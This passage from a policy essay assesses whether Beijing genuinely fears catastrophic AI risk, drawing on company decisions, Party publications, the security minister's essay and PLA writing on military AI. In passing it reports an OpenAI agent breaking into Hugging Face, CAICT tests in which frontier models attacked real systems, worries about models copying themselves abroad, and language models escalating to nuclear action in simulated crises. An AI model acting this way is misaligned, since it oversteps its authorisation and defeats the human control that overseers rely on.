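| No such delay | 0.70 | 0.97 | 32% |

The observer expects even a serious government to allow the model's release 70% of the time. A delay would still be strong evidence of concern, because an unserious government would almost never order one. Seeing no delay lowers the observer's belief that the government is serious by only eight percentage points. Someone who waits for a dramatic act and doesn't see one should become somewhat more doubtful, but should not conclude that Beijing is unconcerned.

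The size of that drop also depends on what outsiders can see. If they would hear of only one in three Chinese delays, the belief falls to about 38% instead of 32%. If no leading Chinese model has failed such a test, Beijing has had nothing to delay, so the lack of a delay is not evidence either way.

People on the partner side of the debate often cite many Chinese statements about AI risk, but these aren't independent pieces of evidence. A government that signed one declaration to gain status would probably sign nine more for the same reason, so the tenth signature adds almost nothing. A long list can therefore look much stronger than it is. If the observer treated all ten declarations as independent, the belief would climb from 40% to about 79%.

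This doesn't establish which probabilities to use. A critic who thinks Beijing might delay a model just to impress Washington would raise the 0.03. At 0.10, for example, a delay lifts the belief to 67% instead of 87%. The example at least makes the disagreement specific, because the two sides would have to say how likely an unworried China was to do the same thing.

### Moonshot and DeepSeek

To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Companies don't usually make their products worse at something on purpose, and Moonshot could have advertised the higher score.

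The sacrifice was fairly small, however. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement even after the filtering. Moonshot then made the weights public on 4 November, so anyone can download the model and retrain it. This makes the filtering more impressive in one respect, because users who have a model's weights can often strip out its trained refusals but can't so easily restore knowledge it never learned. It also makes the filtering look inadequate, since Moonshot can't recall the model if one that still scores 81% turns out to be dangerous.

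Moonshot may have had other reasons to filter. Kimi K3 had misbehaved in the British test, and Chinese agencies were reportedly considering limits on foreign downloads. If Moonshot wanted to keep publishing weights, it had good reason to show that it could do so responsibly. This case comes closest to a reducible cost because Moonshot will recover some of what it gave up if the filtering helps it keep foreign customers and official approval.

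Moonshot's filtering is also a measure against misuse, and it would help little with a model that pursued its own aims. Unless officials asked for the filtering, outsiders can learn something about Moonshot from the decision but very little about Beijing. Imbrie and his colleagues warn that companies may see costs differently from governments, and that their interests may conflict with those of their home countries.

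Other Chinese developers have shown less restraint. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 ranked first in the world on a test of finding software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhipu released the model's weights despite having signed the Seoul safety commitments. Zhou's essay presents the score and the open weights together as a breakthrough for Chinese AI, and also calls for safe development.

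DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. Tests that nobody hears about are worthless as a signal because they can't reassure anyone. They could still be better evidence of what DeepSeek's staff believe than published tests, since a company has little reason to run tests for show if it keeps them private. However, outsiders know about these tests only because someone told them, and that person may have wanted to improve the company's image.

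If DeepSeek had ever held back a model or removed an ability because of these tests, that would be much better evidence of concern than the tests themselves. Testing is cheap compared with training a model, and a company might test simply to avoid surprises. DeepSeek's silence is fairly normal in China, where few leading developers report safety results.

### Rules, enforcement and money

State actions would be better evidence of how concerned China's leaders are. In June 2025 Singer and his colleagues proposed, as an early test, looking at how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July and whether concrete commitments followed. The WAICO proposal and the action plan released that month placed no new duties on Chinese developers. Xi himself spoke at the conference a year later, so leaders' engagement has clearly grown faster than their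 commitments.

China's binding rules on AI mostly concern content, and its AI governance framework is voluntary. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closer to addressing loss of control, but a government that cared only about growth might have issued them too, because businesses won't buy agents that delete their files.

Enforcement would be more revealing than rules, since officials can write a rule for foreign readers but gain little by punishing a successful Chinese company under it. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have fined a developer or blocked a model because people might lose control of it. The authorities can keep a lot quiet, so such a case might have happened without anyone abroad finding out. But keeping it entirely secret would be odd if the purpose was to make other developers more careful.

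Spending would be a good example of a sunk cost, but no reliable figure separates Chinese spending on catastrophic risk from other spending on AI. Even an official total for AI *anquan* would be hard to use, because it might include spending on chatbot censorship and network security. Outsiders also cannot tell how far Chinese companies fall short of the International Dialogues on AI Safety's recommendation to spend one-third of research budgets on safety.

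Spending on more capable AI is also poor evidence that China is unafraid. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the current Five-Year Plan treats AGI as a goal distinct from general-purpose large models. Such a goal doesn't prove that Beijing isn't worried, though some people think it does. Several American companies are building AGI while their leaders warn that it could be catastrophic, and few people conclude that all of those leaders are lying.

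### The warning in *Qiushi*

The hardest Chinese text to weigh is a *Qiushi* article on the global governance of AI containing a warning about human survival. It was published on 16 November 2026 under the name Qing Yuan, with no title or institution. The famous passage is a single sentence. After describing deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan turns to something "even more alarming". Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, then warns about an intelligence explosion.

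jacquesthibs reports Sheehan's judgment that the language is exceptionally strong for such an authoritative outlet, and the content supports that judgment. A warning about human survival is hard to read as concern only for the Party's control over information, whereas a Chinese official's call for "human control" could mean just that. Qing Yuan also describes models as having begun to slip human constraints, which many Chinese texts place in the distant future.

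Translation matters less here than it did with *anquan*. The journal's phrase, 智能爆发, can mean an "intelligence burst" as well as an explosion, and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it in the looser sense. But the rest of the sentence describes AI with goals of its own endangering humanity, so the warning is much the same either way. The warning also goes beyond what most Chinese scientists expect. ChinaTalk finds that more of them now see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, but they don't expect a rapid explosion driven by software alone.

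Sceptics can read the sentence as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan quotes Xi's July speech on the opportunities and challenges of AI and treats it as the guide to governance, but does not attribute the warning about human survival to him. If Xi had adopted that language, a Party author would have had strong reason to quote it.

The article's proposed remedies give sceptics a better argument. Qing Yuan raises the possibility of extinction, then proposes that countries begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on these might build trust but wouldn't directly address an AI with goals of its own. Qing Yuan wants red lines and permanent human control but doesn't say where the lines should be. The article also attacks unilateral export controls and asks governments to leave industry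 room to experiment. A diplomat who wanted foreign chips and a larger role for WAICO could have written nearly all of it without fearing AI.

The lack of any Chinese call to slow AI down is less telling because, as Thorbecke notes, Beijing sees American calls to do so as an attempt to hold China back. An official who was frightened of AI but shared that suspicion would probably ask for global governance rather than a pause, as Qing Yuan does.

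Other Party publications have taken different lines this year:

- **February:** *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi about the dangers of superintelligence. The English version carries the headline "Better slow than sorry", according to China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).
- **May:** Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy that belongs to CnAISDA, used an article in *Qiushi* to stress Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China.
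- **June:** a contributor to *Red Flag Manuscript*, a journal carried on *Qiushi*'s website, called AI a tool and treated panic about machines replacing humans as a confusion that could lead to strategic mistakes.
- **July:** after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website reported a growing view that loss of control was a real risk. It blamed lax American policy for the incident and rejected any idea of refusing to develop AI.
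- **September:** an opinion piece answering the American calls for a slower pace appeared under the title China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026).

The texts from *Qiushi*'s own site described AI as a tool in June, a real risk in July and a threat to human survival in November. These may not show a trend, because different people wrote them, with different amounts of authority, and two were responding to particular events or debates. The state security minister's September essay, which has its own authority, doesn't mention human extinction. The November warning does seem deliberate, though. Eleven days after the article appeared, *Qiushi*'s website republished the article's section on risks with the warning intact, so nobody powerful enough to remove it had insisted on doing so.

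Beijing gave up almost nothing by publishing the sentence, so in Fearon's terms it is close to cheap talk. Cheap talk can still carry information when misleading the audience would hurt the speaker. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership expects of them. If the leaders thought AI posed no threat to humanity, telling their own officials otherwise would confuse the people they rely on to spread AI through the economy. The article is therefore stronger evidence of concern than a speech to foreigners would be. It would be stronger still if it were about domestic regulation rather than global governance, where the warning also serves Chinese diplomacy.

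The sentence is better evidence that influential people in the Party believe the danger is real than that the leaders would give up anything to reduce it. Someone might reasonably think it twice as likely to appear if those people believe this as if they don't, which would raise a 40% estimate that they do to about 57%. But the sentence should hardly change anyone's view of whether the leaders would give something up, because leaders unwilling to make any sacrifice could have approved it just as easily. Sheehan's point is about the strength of the language and the sceptics' is about policy, so both can be right.

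### The same test for Washington

An observer in Beijing who applied these standards to the United States would find similarly few acts that an insincere government would be unlikely to take. On 29 September 2026 the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Breaking the agreement would embarrass a company, so it constrains the companies slightly, as the Chinese companies' 2024 pledge does. But a White House that wanted only to look responsible would probably have sought the same agreement.

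That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Changing the name takes almost no effort and is not evidence either way about fear of AI. The order also gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, as part of an effort to bring the states' differing AI rules under federal oversight. Whether that effort counts for or against American seriousness depends on whether the federal rules turn out stricter than the state rules they replace.

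US export controls have cost American chipmakers sales in China, but they are weak evidence that the US government is concerned about catastrophic AI risk, because a government that wanted only to stay ahead of its rival would have imposed them too. Chinese censorship rules are similarly weak evidence of concern in Beijing. An American company's decision to hold back a model also does not prove what the White House believes, just as Moonshot's filtering does not prove what Xi believes.

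Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest but vital. Safety work that each country does at home could give the other the evidence of concern it lacks, provided that the work limits what the country's own developers may do and that the other side can see it. The second condition is much harder for China to meet. American reporters, courts and whistleblowers expose a good deal about what their government and companies do, so an American safety measure that nobody has heard of probably doesn't exist, whereas a Chinese one might.

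## Does the Party's demand for control make it warier of uncontrollable AI?

Some Westerners think that the Party's authoritarianism makes it more likely to fear losing control of AI. They argue that the Party tolerates no independent centre of power and that an uncontrollable AI would be one, so the Party has a stronger motive than most governments to prevent it. Elon Musk said in July 2023 that he had warned senior officials in China that a superintelligence built there would threaten the government's sovereignty. He thought they took the warning seriously. The physicist Max Tegmark has similarly argued that Beijing would restrict such systems to protect itself, not as a favour to Washington.

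The argument appeals to people who distrust Beijing, because it doesn't depend on the Party's goodwill. Its premise, that the Party demands control, is also well supported. According to The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Chinese citizens gained many personal freedoms as the private economy grew, but the authorities consistently refused to allow "any form of independent organizing". The Party has also accepted large losses to keep business under its control. In November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators less than two weeks earlier. They also had ordinary financial reasons to worry about Ant's lending, but few governments would have intervened so late.

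The claim that the Party has a stronger motive than other governments is harder to defend. An AI that seized power would take everything from any government, so the Party has no special reason to fear that outcome. It has more to lose than a democracy from smaller failures, such as a chatbot that speaks freely about the 1989 Tiananmen killings or a company that gains political influence through its models. The Party's extra motive therefore applies more to political dangers than to catastrophic ones.

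### Controlling people and controlling models

Experience in controlling speech doesn't teach a government how to control an AI agent. A developer can check for forbidden answers, like those in Colville's chatbot test, by reading what the model writes. An agent's actions are harder to check. Hu Naying, an official at the state research academy CAICT, explains in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A warning about AI overstepping its limits") that telling a model not to go online is no substitute for cutting its network connection, and that an agent's abnormal actions can go unnoticed among many normal ones.

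Hu writes that the risk is spreading from harmful content to models that exceed their authority. In CAICT's own tests, some frontier models attacked real systems under particular conditions. Hu doesn't think this proves that AI has generally escaped control, but says Chinese methods for testing dangerous autonomous abilities and for monitoring models after release still need work.

Censorship has given China the bureaucratic power to stop a product, though not the technical skill to make it safe. Public-facing AI services must pass a government security review and register before launch, as Martin notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). Regulators would not need a new agency to add a test of whether a model obeys a shutdown command. This power makes it easier for officials to act if they are worried about uncontrollable AI, but it isn't evidence that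 they are worried.

### Pulling the plug

A government used to getting its way may worry less about losing control. The Straits Times imagined Beijing responding by pulling the plug and imposing an internet blackout. That response has a precedent in 2009, when the authorities cut Xinjiang off from most of the internet for about ten months after deadly riots in Ürümqi.

Shutting down the network worked against people who needed it to organise. It would work against a rogue AI only if someone noticed in time and the system had not copied itself to computers abroad. Officials would also have to accept the disruption, which will grow as the AI+ initiative puts agents into more factories and offices.

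Some Chinese commentators regard fear of uncontrollable AI as a passing reaction to something new. An editorial in the business daily Yicai, *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), compared it to early anxiety about steam engines and cars, and advised against slowing down. The editorial doesn't show what Xi thinks, but if Chinese leaders share this confidence, the control argument fails, because leaders who were sure they could always switch AI off would have no reason to treat it as a rival centre of power.

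AI also helps the Party control people, which gives it more reason to build the technology. Before generative AI, Chinese leaders understood AI mainly through particular uses, including computer vision for surveillance, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An authoritarian government depends on police and soldiers who might refuse an order. Machines could reduce that dependence, but only if they obeyed. The Party therefore has good reason to fund research that keeps AI obedient, and much less reason to build weaker AI.

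### Chen Yixin's six risks

If the control argument is right, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, should be among the first to worry about AI itself, because his job is to guard the Party against threats to its rule. He published his essay on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by the CAC. In Cowhig's translation, Chen begins with eight points from Xi's statements on AI, the first being that AI must be treated as a strategic industry. He then lists six risks, which the table gives in his order, as 金融界 reproduces them, with who or what he blames.

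| Risk | Who or what Chen blames |
|---|---|
| 1. Political security | "Hostile forces" that use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours |
| 2. Cyberattack | Countries and organisations that can find and exploit software flaws automatically |
| 3. Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies, careless Chinese users of foreign AI, and open-source agents that outsiders can hijack |
| 4. Technology monopoly | Governments that use export controls and closed systems to hold others back |
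| 5. Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, automated decisions and outdated laws |
| 6. Warfare | AI used for intelligence, targeting and decisions, as in the US and Israeli conflict with Iran |

Most of these dangers come from people, often foreigners. Chen dwells on the technology's own failings only under social governance, where his concerns are bias, privacy and who is legally responsible for a machine's decision. When he mentions the "lobster" agents that became popular in China in early 2026, he worries that an outsider could take over their access to a user's device, not that the agents might misuse it themselves.

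China Daily reports that Chen wants a monitoring platform, new laws, closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and more research on chips and software. None of this requires slower development. The monitoring platform could help against an AI escaping control, but only if someone designed it to look for that.

Each camp can find support in Chen's essay. Those who think Beijing ranks other dangers higher point to the order in which the essay lists them. Bloomberg's report *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) concluded that Chen sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Thorbecke wrote that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart.

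People who see China as a rival can cite the complaint about export controls and the silence about China's own hacking, which Martin notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) sets Chen's warnings beside Beijing's refusal to slow down. People who see China as a possible partner can answer that Western governments share Chen's fear of automated cyberattack. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had given a similar warning in June.

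The order of Chen's list probably has more to do with his job than with AI, since political security is one of his ministry's main tasks, as China Leadership Monitor explains. His list of threats to China in general, published in *Qiushi* in April, also began with foreign-backed subversion, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). In an earlier essay for the CAC's magazine, he had called online rumours the most common hazard, as Liu reports in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure*. Chen's AI essay may not have been a reply to Amodei's, published the day before, since Chen had already written for the same magazine the previous September, according to Jiang's *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025).

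Chen's omission of loss of control is better evidence than the order of his list. Xi had spoken about it in July, so Chen could safely have added it as a seventh risk. His decision not to suggests that the security apparatus did not yet treat it as one of its own problems, which counts against the control argument.

Xi's July speech supports the argument, but less than it first seems to. Xi said that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology. In its commentary on the speech, Xinhua warned of machines that begin to "think for themselves", but its examples of what could go wrong were biased algorithms, online echo chambers and misuse of data. The journalists interpreted a new phrase in terms of older worries, and officials may do the same.

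### Accidents and secrecy

Even a frightened leadership could fail to prevent a disaster if it learned of the problem too late. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers argue that AI catastrophes are especially likely to begin in China. They attribute this risk to the Party's push to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of information about accidents. They also argue that countries slightly behind in a technology race tend to take the greatest risks. They define a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and at first overwhelms it. A financial meltdown could qualify, so their argument covers much more than loss of control.

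Drexel had made a similar case with Hannah Kelley in CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), which opens with the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Secrecy helped cause that accident. Soviet specialists knew that inserting the reactor's control rods could briefly increase its power, but the operators had not been properly warned. Kelley told Joe Webster, in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, that China has a similar problem, citing the harassment and detention of people who raised the alarm about contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and COVID-19 in Wuhan.

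The historical cases in *Catalyzing Crisis* support the argument unevenly:

- **The Great Leap Forward (1958–62):** officials invented huge harvests, a practice known as "launching a satellite", according to The Daily Economy's *China’s AI Hype Echoes Mao’s ‘Satellite’ Era*. The state took grain on the basis of such figures, and tens of millions of people starved. No case shows the danger of hidden bad news more clearly, but Mao's China is a poor guide to how Beijing regulates technology today.
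- **Commercial satellite launches:** in 1996 a Long March rocket crashed near its launch site. Officials reported six deaths, and foreign observers suspected many more. Yet after another failure that August, the Long March family went 15 years without losing a rocket outright. USCC's *The Final Frontier* (2025), from a commission that advises the US Congress, now treats China's space industry as a formidable competitor. Secrecy did not stop the engineers from learning.
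- **COVID-19:** after SARS, Beijing dismissed its health minister and built an online system through which hospitals could report outbreaks directly to the centre. In Wuhan, local officials kept early COVID-19 cases out of it. This is the most worrying case for AI, because the reform was designed to prevent exactly that.

Other cases show Beijing slowing an important technology after an accident. When two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, killing 40 people, workers buried part of the wreckage and censors restricted coverage. Within weeks, however, the government had ordered trains to run more slowly and suspended approvals for new railway projects. Coal mining deaths fell from almost 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year by 2020, after Beijing closed thousands of small mines and tightened enforcement.

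Five days after the 2011 earthquake that caused Japan's Fukushima nuclear disaster, Beijing suspended approvals of new nuclear plants, and it resumed them in late 2012 under stricter standards. This counts against the prediction that an AI accident abroad would matter little to Chinese leaders. But China was not racing anyone to build nuclear plants, so the pause gave no rival a lead.

These cases suggest that Beijing often learns from disasters once it can no longer hide them, and that secrecy mostly delays this learning. The delay may matter more with AI, because a system that copies itself could spread while a manager is still too afraid to report it.

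It is uncertain whether such a disaster is more likely to start in China. The best-known escape of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved an American company's agent, but a similar incident at a Chinese laboratory might never have become public.

### Telling the two fears apart

The Party is hostile to rival power and would probably act against an AI that its leaders saw as a rival. It is less clear whether they think AI could become one. The *Qiushi* warning suggests that some influential people do, while Chen's essay and the confidence in an off switch suggest that others don't. It is even less certain that fear would lead to prevention, because the leaders depend on subordinates who may hide bad news.

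Chinese rules for models that never reach the public would help to show whether fear of political dissent or fear of losing control of AI is driving policy. A censor has little reason to care about a model that only a laboratory's own engineers can use, but someone who fears losing control of AI has to care, because the model could escape before its release. China's registration system covers services offered to the public. Hu wants risk management to begin during research and testing, and independent tests before highly autonomous models are released. If Beijing made both compulsory, and the tests covered models' actions as well as the content they produce, fear of dissent would be a poor explanation for the rules.

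The Party's treatment of its own AI would be equally good evidence of whether it fears the technology itself or only rivals. Fear of the technology would lead it to limit what its police and censors' AI systems could do without human approval, even if this weakened surveillance somewhat, whereas a Party worried only about rivals would exempt those systems.

The two fears also call for opposite responses when an engineer reveals that a model nearly escaped. A government worried about its image has reason to punish the engineer, while one worried about the model needs engineers to speak up. Hu calls for better incident reporting, but a duty to report would achieve little if people expected to be punished for it. If Beijing protected engineers who reported their own company's near misses, that would be strong evidence that it fears losing control of AI.

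## What Chinese military doctrine shows

The armed forces are the hardest test of whether the Party would limit its own AI, because a commander who waits for a human to approve an AI's decisions may lose to one who doesn't. Chinese officers have written a great deal about using AI to fight faster, but how much concern they express about losing control of it varies from one text to another.

### Intelligentized warfare

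Chinese planners divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA) modern weapons, informatization connects them through networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI to interpret the data and speed up decisions. In the third stage they expect "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is central to command, weapons and decisions. In 2017 Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. The State Council Information Office wrote in its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, that such warfare was "on the horizon" (quoted in Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*). Analysts at NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, took the phrase only as a hint that Beijing was aware of a new form of war.

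Bresnick notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and keeps its definitions deliberately vague. Outsiders therefore rely on officers' articles, engineers' papers and purchase requests, none of which commits the PLA to anything.

Much of this writing concerns the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. In a RAND study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found Chinese research on AI for nearly every step, from recognising radar signals to judging whether a drone is a decoy or about to attack. Two authors from an air defence brigade described a system, similar to order dispatch, that takes a live list of targets, compares the available weapons, assigns the strikes and completes the kill chain "autonomously".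 They call this decision support, although people have little left to decide once the system has the list.

Drone swarms raise the same issue. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expect unmanned systems to become the "main actors" in war. In January 2026, state television reported that one operator could control more than 200 of the university's drones. Nobody can judge 200 drones' choices one by one, so the operator would set the mission and software would divide up the work.

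PLA authors do give people a role. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that AI cannot take responsibility for its actions, so its users must understand its limits and establish who is accountable. This argument supports training officers well, but it leaves open which decisions a machine may never make. The clearest limit Beijing has publicly set concerns nuclear weapons.

The PLA also has its own reasons to hand decisions to machines. It has long complained of "five incapables", such as officers' inability to assess a situation independently or deploy forces, and it hopes AI will compensate for these weaknesses. If corruption among senior officers continues, its leaders might also use AI in command to get round disloyalty, according to NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*.

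Party control could slow such systems too. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that centralised decision-making may stop the PLA from making full use of them. Larry Wortzel, a China military specialist, told The Washington Times (2025) that political commissars, who rank equally with commanders, may hinder rapid decisions. To keep control, the Party could involve a commissar in the decision or replace an officer it distrusts with AI, but neither choice would show that it fears uncontrollable AI.

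### Three samples of military writing

Two of the largest recent studies come from Georgetown's CSET. Bresnick read journal articles by Chinese defence experts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what PLA units had tried to buy. The RAND study covers journals and military news.

| Study | Sample | Dates of the texts | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 articles, 59 of them studied closely | 2020–22 | Many authors distrust current AI and fear that it will make wars harder to contain |
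| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal articles and news pieces | January 2024–July 2025 | Authors concentrate on kill chains and logistics, with little on uncontrolled AI or escalation |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 public purchase requests | 2023–24 | The PLA is experimenting with AI for decisions, sensing and targeting in every domain |

Different samples probably explain much of the apparent contradiction between the first two findings. Bresnick searched a Chinese academic database for "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" alongside terms such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon". People who write about AI and strategic stability often do so because they think AI might upset it. He then focused on the 59 articles that discussed obstacles to military AI. This was a sensible way to find out what Chinese experts worry about, but it can't show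 how common those worries are.

Wang and colleagues began with 16 journals, including *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Acta Armamentarii*. An engineer writing in one of these about a better tracking algorithm has no particular reason to discuss accidental war. The researchers also sometimes had only an abstract or summary, because some journals don't put full texts online. The two studies therefore can't show whether the PLA lost interest in escalation after 2022.

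Only 20 of Bresnick's 59 articles had authors affiliated with the PLA. Another 16 came from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities, and most of the rest gave no affiliation. Even the PLA authors may not know about the newest weapons, or may not be free to discuss them. The authors may also have withheld some criticism through self-censorship, though they were mainly addressing other Chinese experts and had little reason to shape their arguments for foreign readers.

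The Chinese scholars' greatest fear was that AI would make a crisis harder to manage. Bresnick (2024) reports in a companion article, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, that almost every paper on the subject predicted this. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology warned of greater "uncertainty and uncontrollability" in crises, and others feared that malfunctions could lead to nuclear war. An earlier CSET study also found Chinese experts worried about unintended escalation, so the result doesn't depend on one set of articles.

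This fear conflicts with established Chinese military theory, according to which Beijing can control the course of a crisis and sometimes gain from it. If these scholars persuaded their superiors, China might take fewer risks around Taiwan. Bresnick sees no sign that Beijing will soon change its official approach.

Fear of escalation differs somewhat from fear of losing control of AI. Bresnick's examples of the doubts in these articles include eight about the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do and only two about whether people can control them. One of those two is close to the Western worry, since its author warns that humans may be unable to control AI systems completely and that this could endanger society. Most of the other doubts are about weapons that don't work properly, which an officer might want to fix by building better AI rather than less of it. But an accidental nuclear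 war would be a catastrophe even if people had not lost control of AI, so these articles do show concern about catastrophic risk.

The RAND paper gives several possible reasons for the silence. PLA researchers may not care about uncontrolled AI or may not appreciate the danger, they may discuss it only in classified journals, or they may leave it to civilians. The same search found no articles devoted to making military AI "politically reliable", although China's civilian regulators constantly write rules about this. Wang and colleagues suspect that the PLA takes political reliability for granted. The lack of such articles doesn't mean the Party is indifferent to whether its army's AI is loyal, so silence about loss of control is also poor evidence of indifference.

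Purchase requests are in one way better evidence than articles, because a unit that asks for a system presumably wants it. One request was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to predict foreign unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. But most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among the requests, but they had no access to classified ones. They also did not try to count how many requests served each purpose.

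The forecasting tools could be dangerous without controlling any weapons or making any decisions, because a leader who relied on their advice could start a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

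### Promises of human control

China's promises about military AI have mostly left the PLA free to build what it wants. The 2018 paper on autonomous weapons that made Gregory Allen suspicious proposes banning weapons that are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, can't be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. The paper is usually read as covering only weapons with all five features, so an off switch would exempt a weapon. Since generals want to be able to stop their weapons, the ban would rule out little that they want to build. But the same definition is a fairly good description of loss of control, so by 2018 Chinese diplomats had evidently thought about machines that nobody could stop.

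China has also been selective about what it endorses at the international summits on responsible military AI. It joined a non-binding call to action in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed blueprint that stressed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not.

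In November 2024, two months after the refusal in Seoul, Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." An objection to that principle therefore can't easily explain the refusal. Sullivan adds that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China exposed a difference with Russia by agreeing with the United States. That small diplomatic disadvantage makes the statement slightly better evidence than most declarations.

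The statement covers only the decision itself, so AI could still interpret early warnings of an attack or advise the leader who decides. A Chinese paper in Bresnick's sample warns against using unexplainable algorithms in nuclear command or early-warning systems.

Two years later the Trump administration announced a much broader understanding. Bessent described it on CNBC the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Using "SI" for super intelligence, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

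These are different promises. Commanders who ordered an invasion and then let drones choose their own targets would comply with Bessent's last version, because people launched the operation, but not with his first, which covers every military decision. Even the first requires only that people be "involved". An officer who spent a few seconds approving each target an AI had picked would be involved, but might not have much control.

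The Chinese record contains none of the three versions. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* (safety or security) risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He did not mention weapons or the armed forces. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, whereas it reports an action plan for stable relations as something both sides agreed on. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had also urged human control of AI at the White House in September, so his words in Shenzhen are not evidence of a new military promise.

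Bessent may have been describing a private understanding that Beijing chose not to publish, since official summaries omit a lot. Or he may have turned Xi's general formula into a military one. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. If China's defence ministry issued a statement in Bessent's terms, that would show that Beijing accepted them, but not that the PLA followed them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that nobody has a method for verifying whether a military model would make catastrophically escalatory decisions.

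### Why armies build what they fear

Even a complete set of PLA documents might not show how much Chinese leaders fear AI, because people write them for many reasons. Some are ambitious for their country. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wants AI to help create a "new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. Others want to protect their budgets. In one article Bresnick studied, a vice chairman of China's sensor industry alliance complained about the quality of Chinese sensors and asked for an industrial policy to fund companies that make the materials for better ones. He may have been right about the quality, but his industry would benefit from such a policy.

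Deterrence is another motive. Before the military parade of September 2025, state media advertised the "unmanned intelligent" forces that would take part. A parade is better evidence of what Beijing wants rivals to believe than of what the PLA would trust a machine to do.

Chinese military warnings about AI can also serve as criticism of rival countries. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that autonomous weapons would make it easier to start wars, but used an unnamed "hegemonic country" as their example. When Google loosened its limits on military uses of AI in 2025, a PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". People who see China as a rival can fairly point out that the PLA wants many of the same weapons, though it may still fear an enemy having them.

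Many of the writers Bresnick studied expected AI to encourage arms races and pre-emptive strikes, yet they seemed to favour building it because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning. China's leaders might reason the same way. Western analysts argued over a similar possibility when they read Soviet doctrine on nuclear war. Leaders could order AI weapons whether or not they feared the risks, so such orders are weak evidence of how worried China's leaders are.

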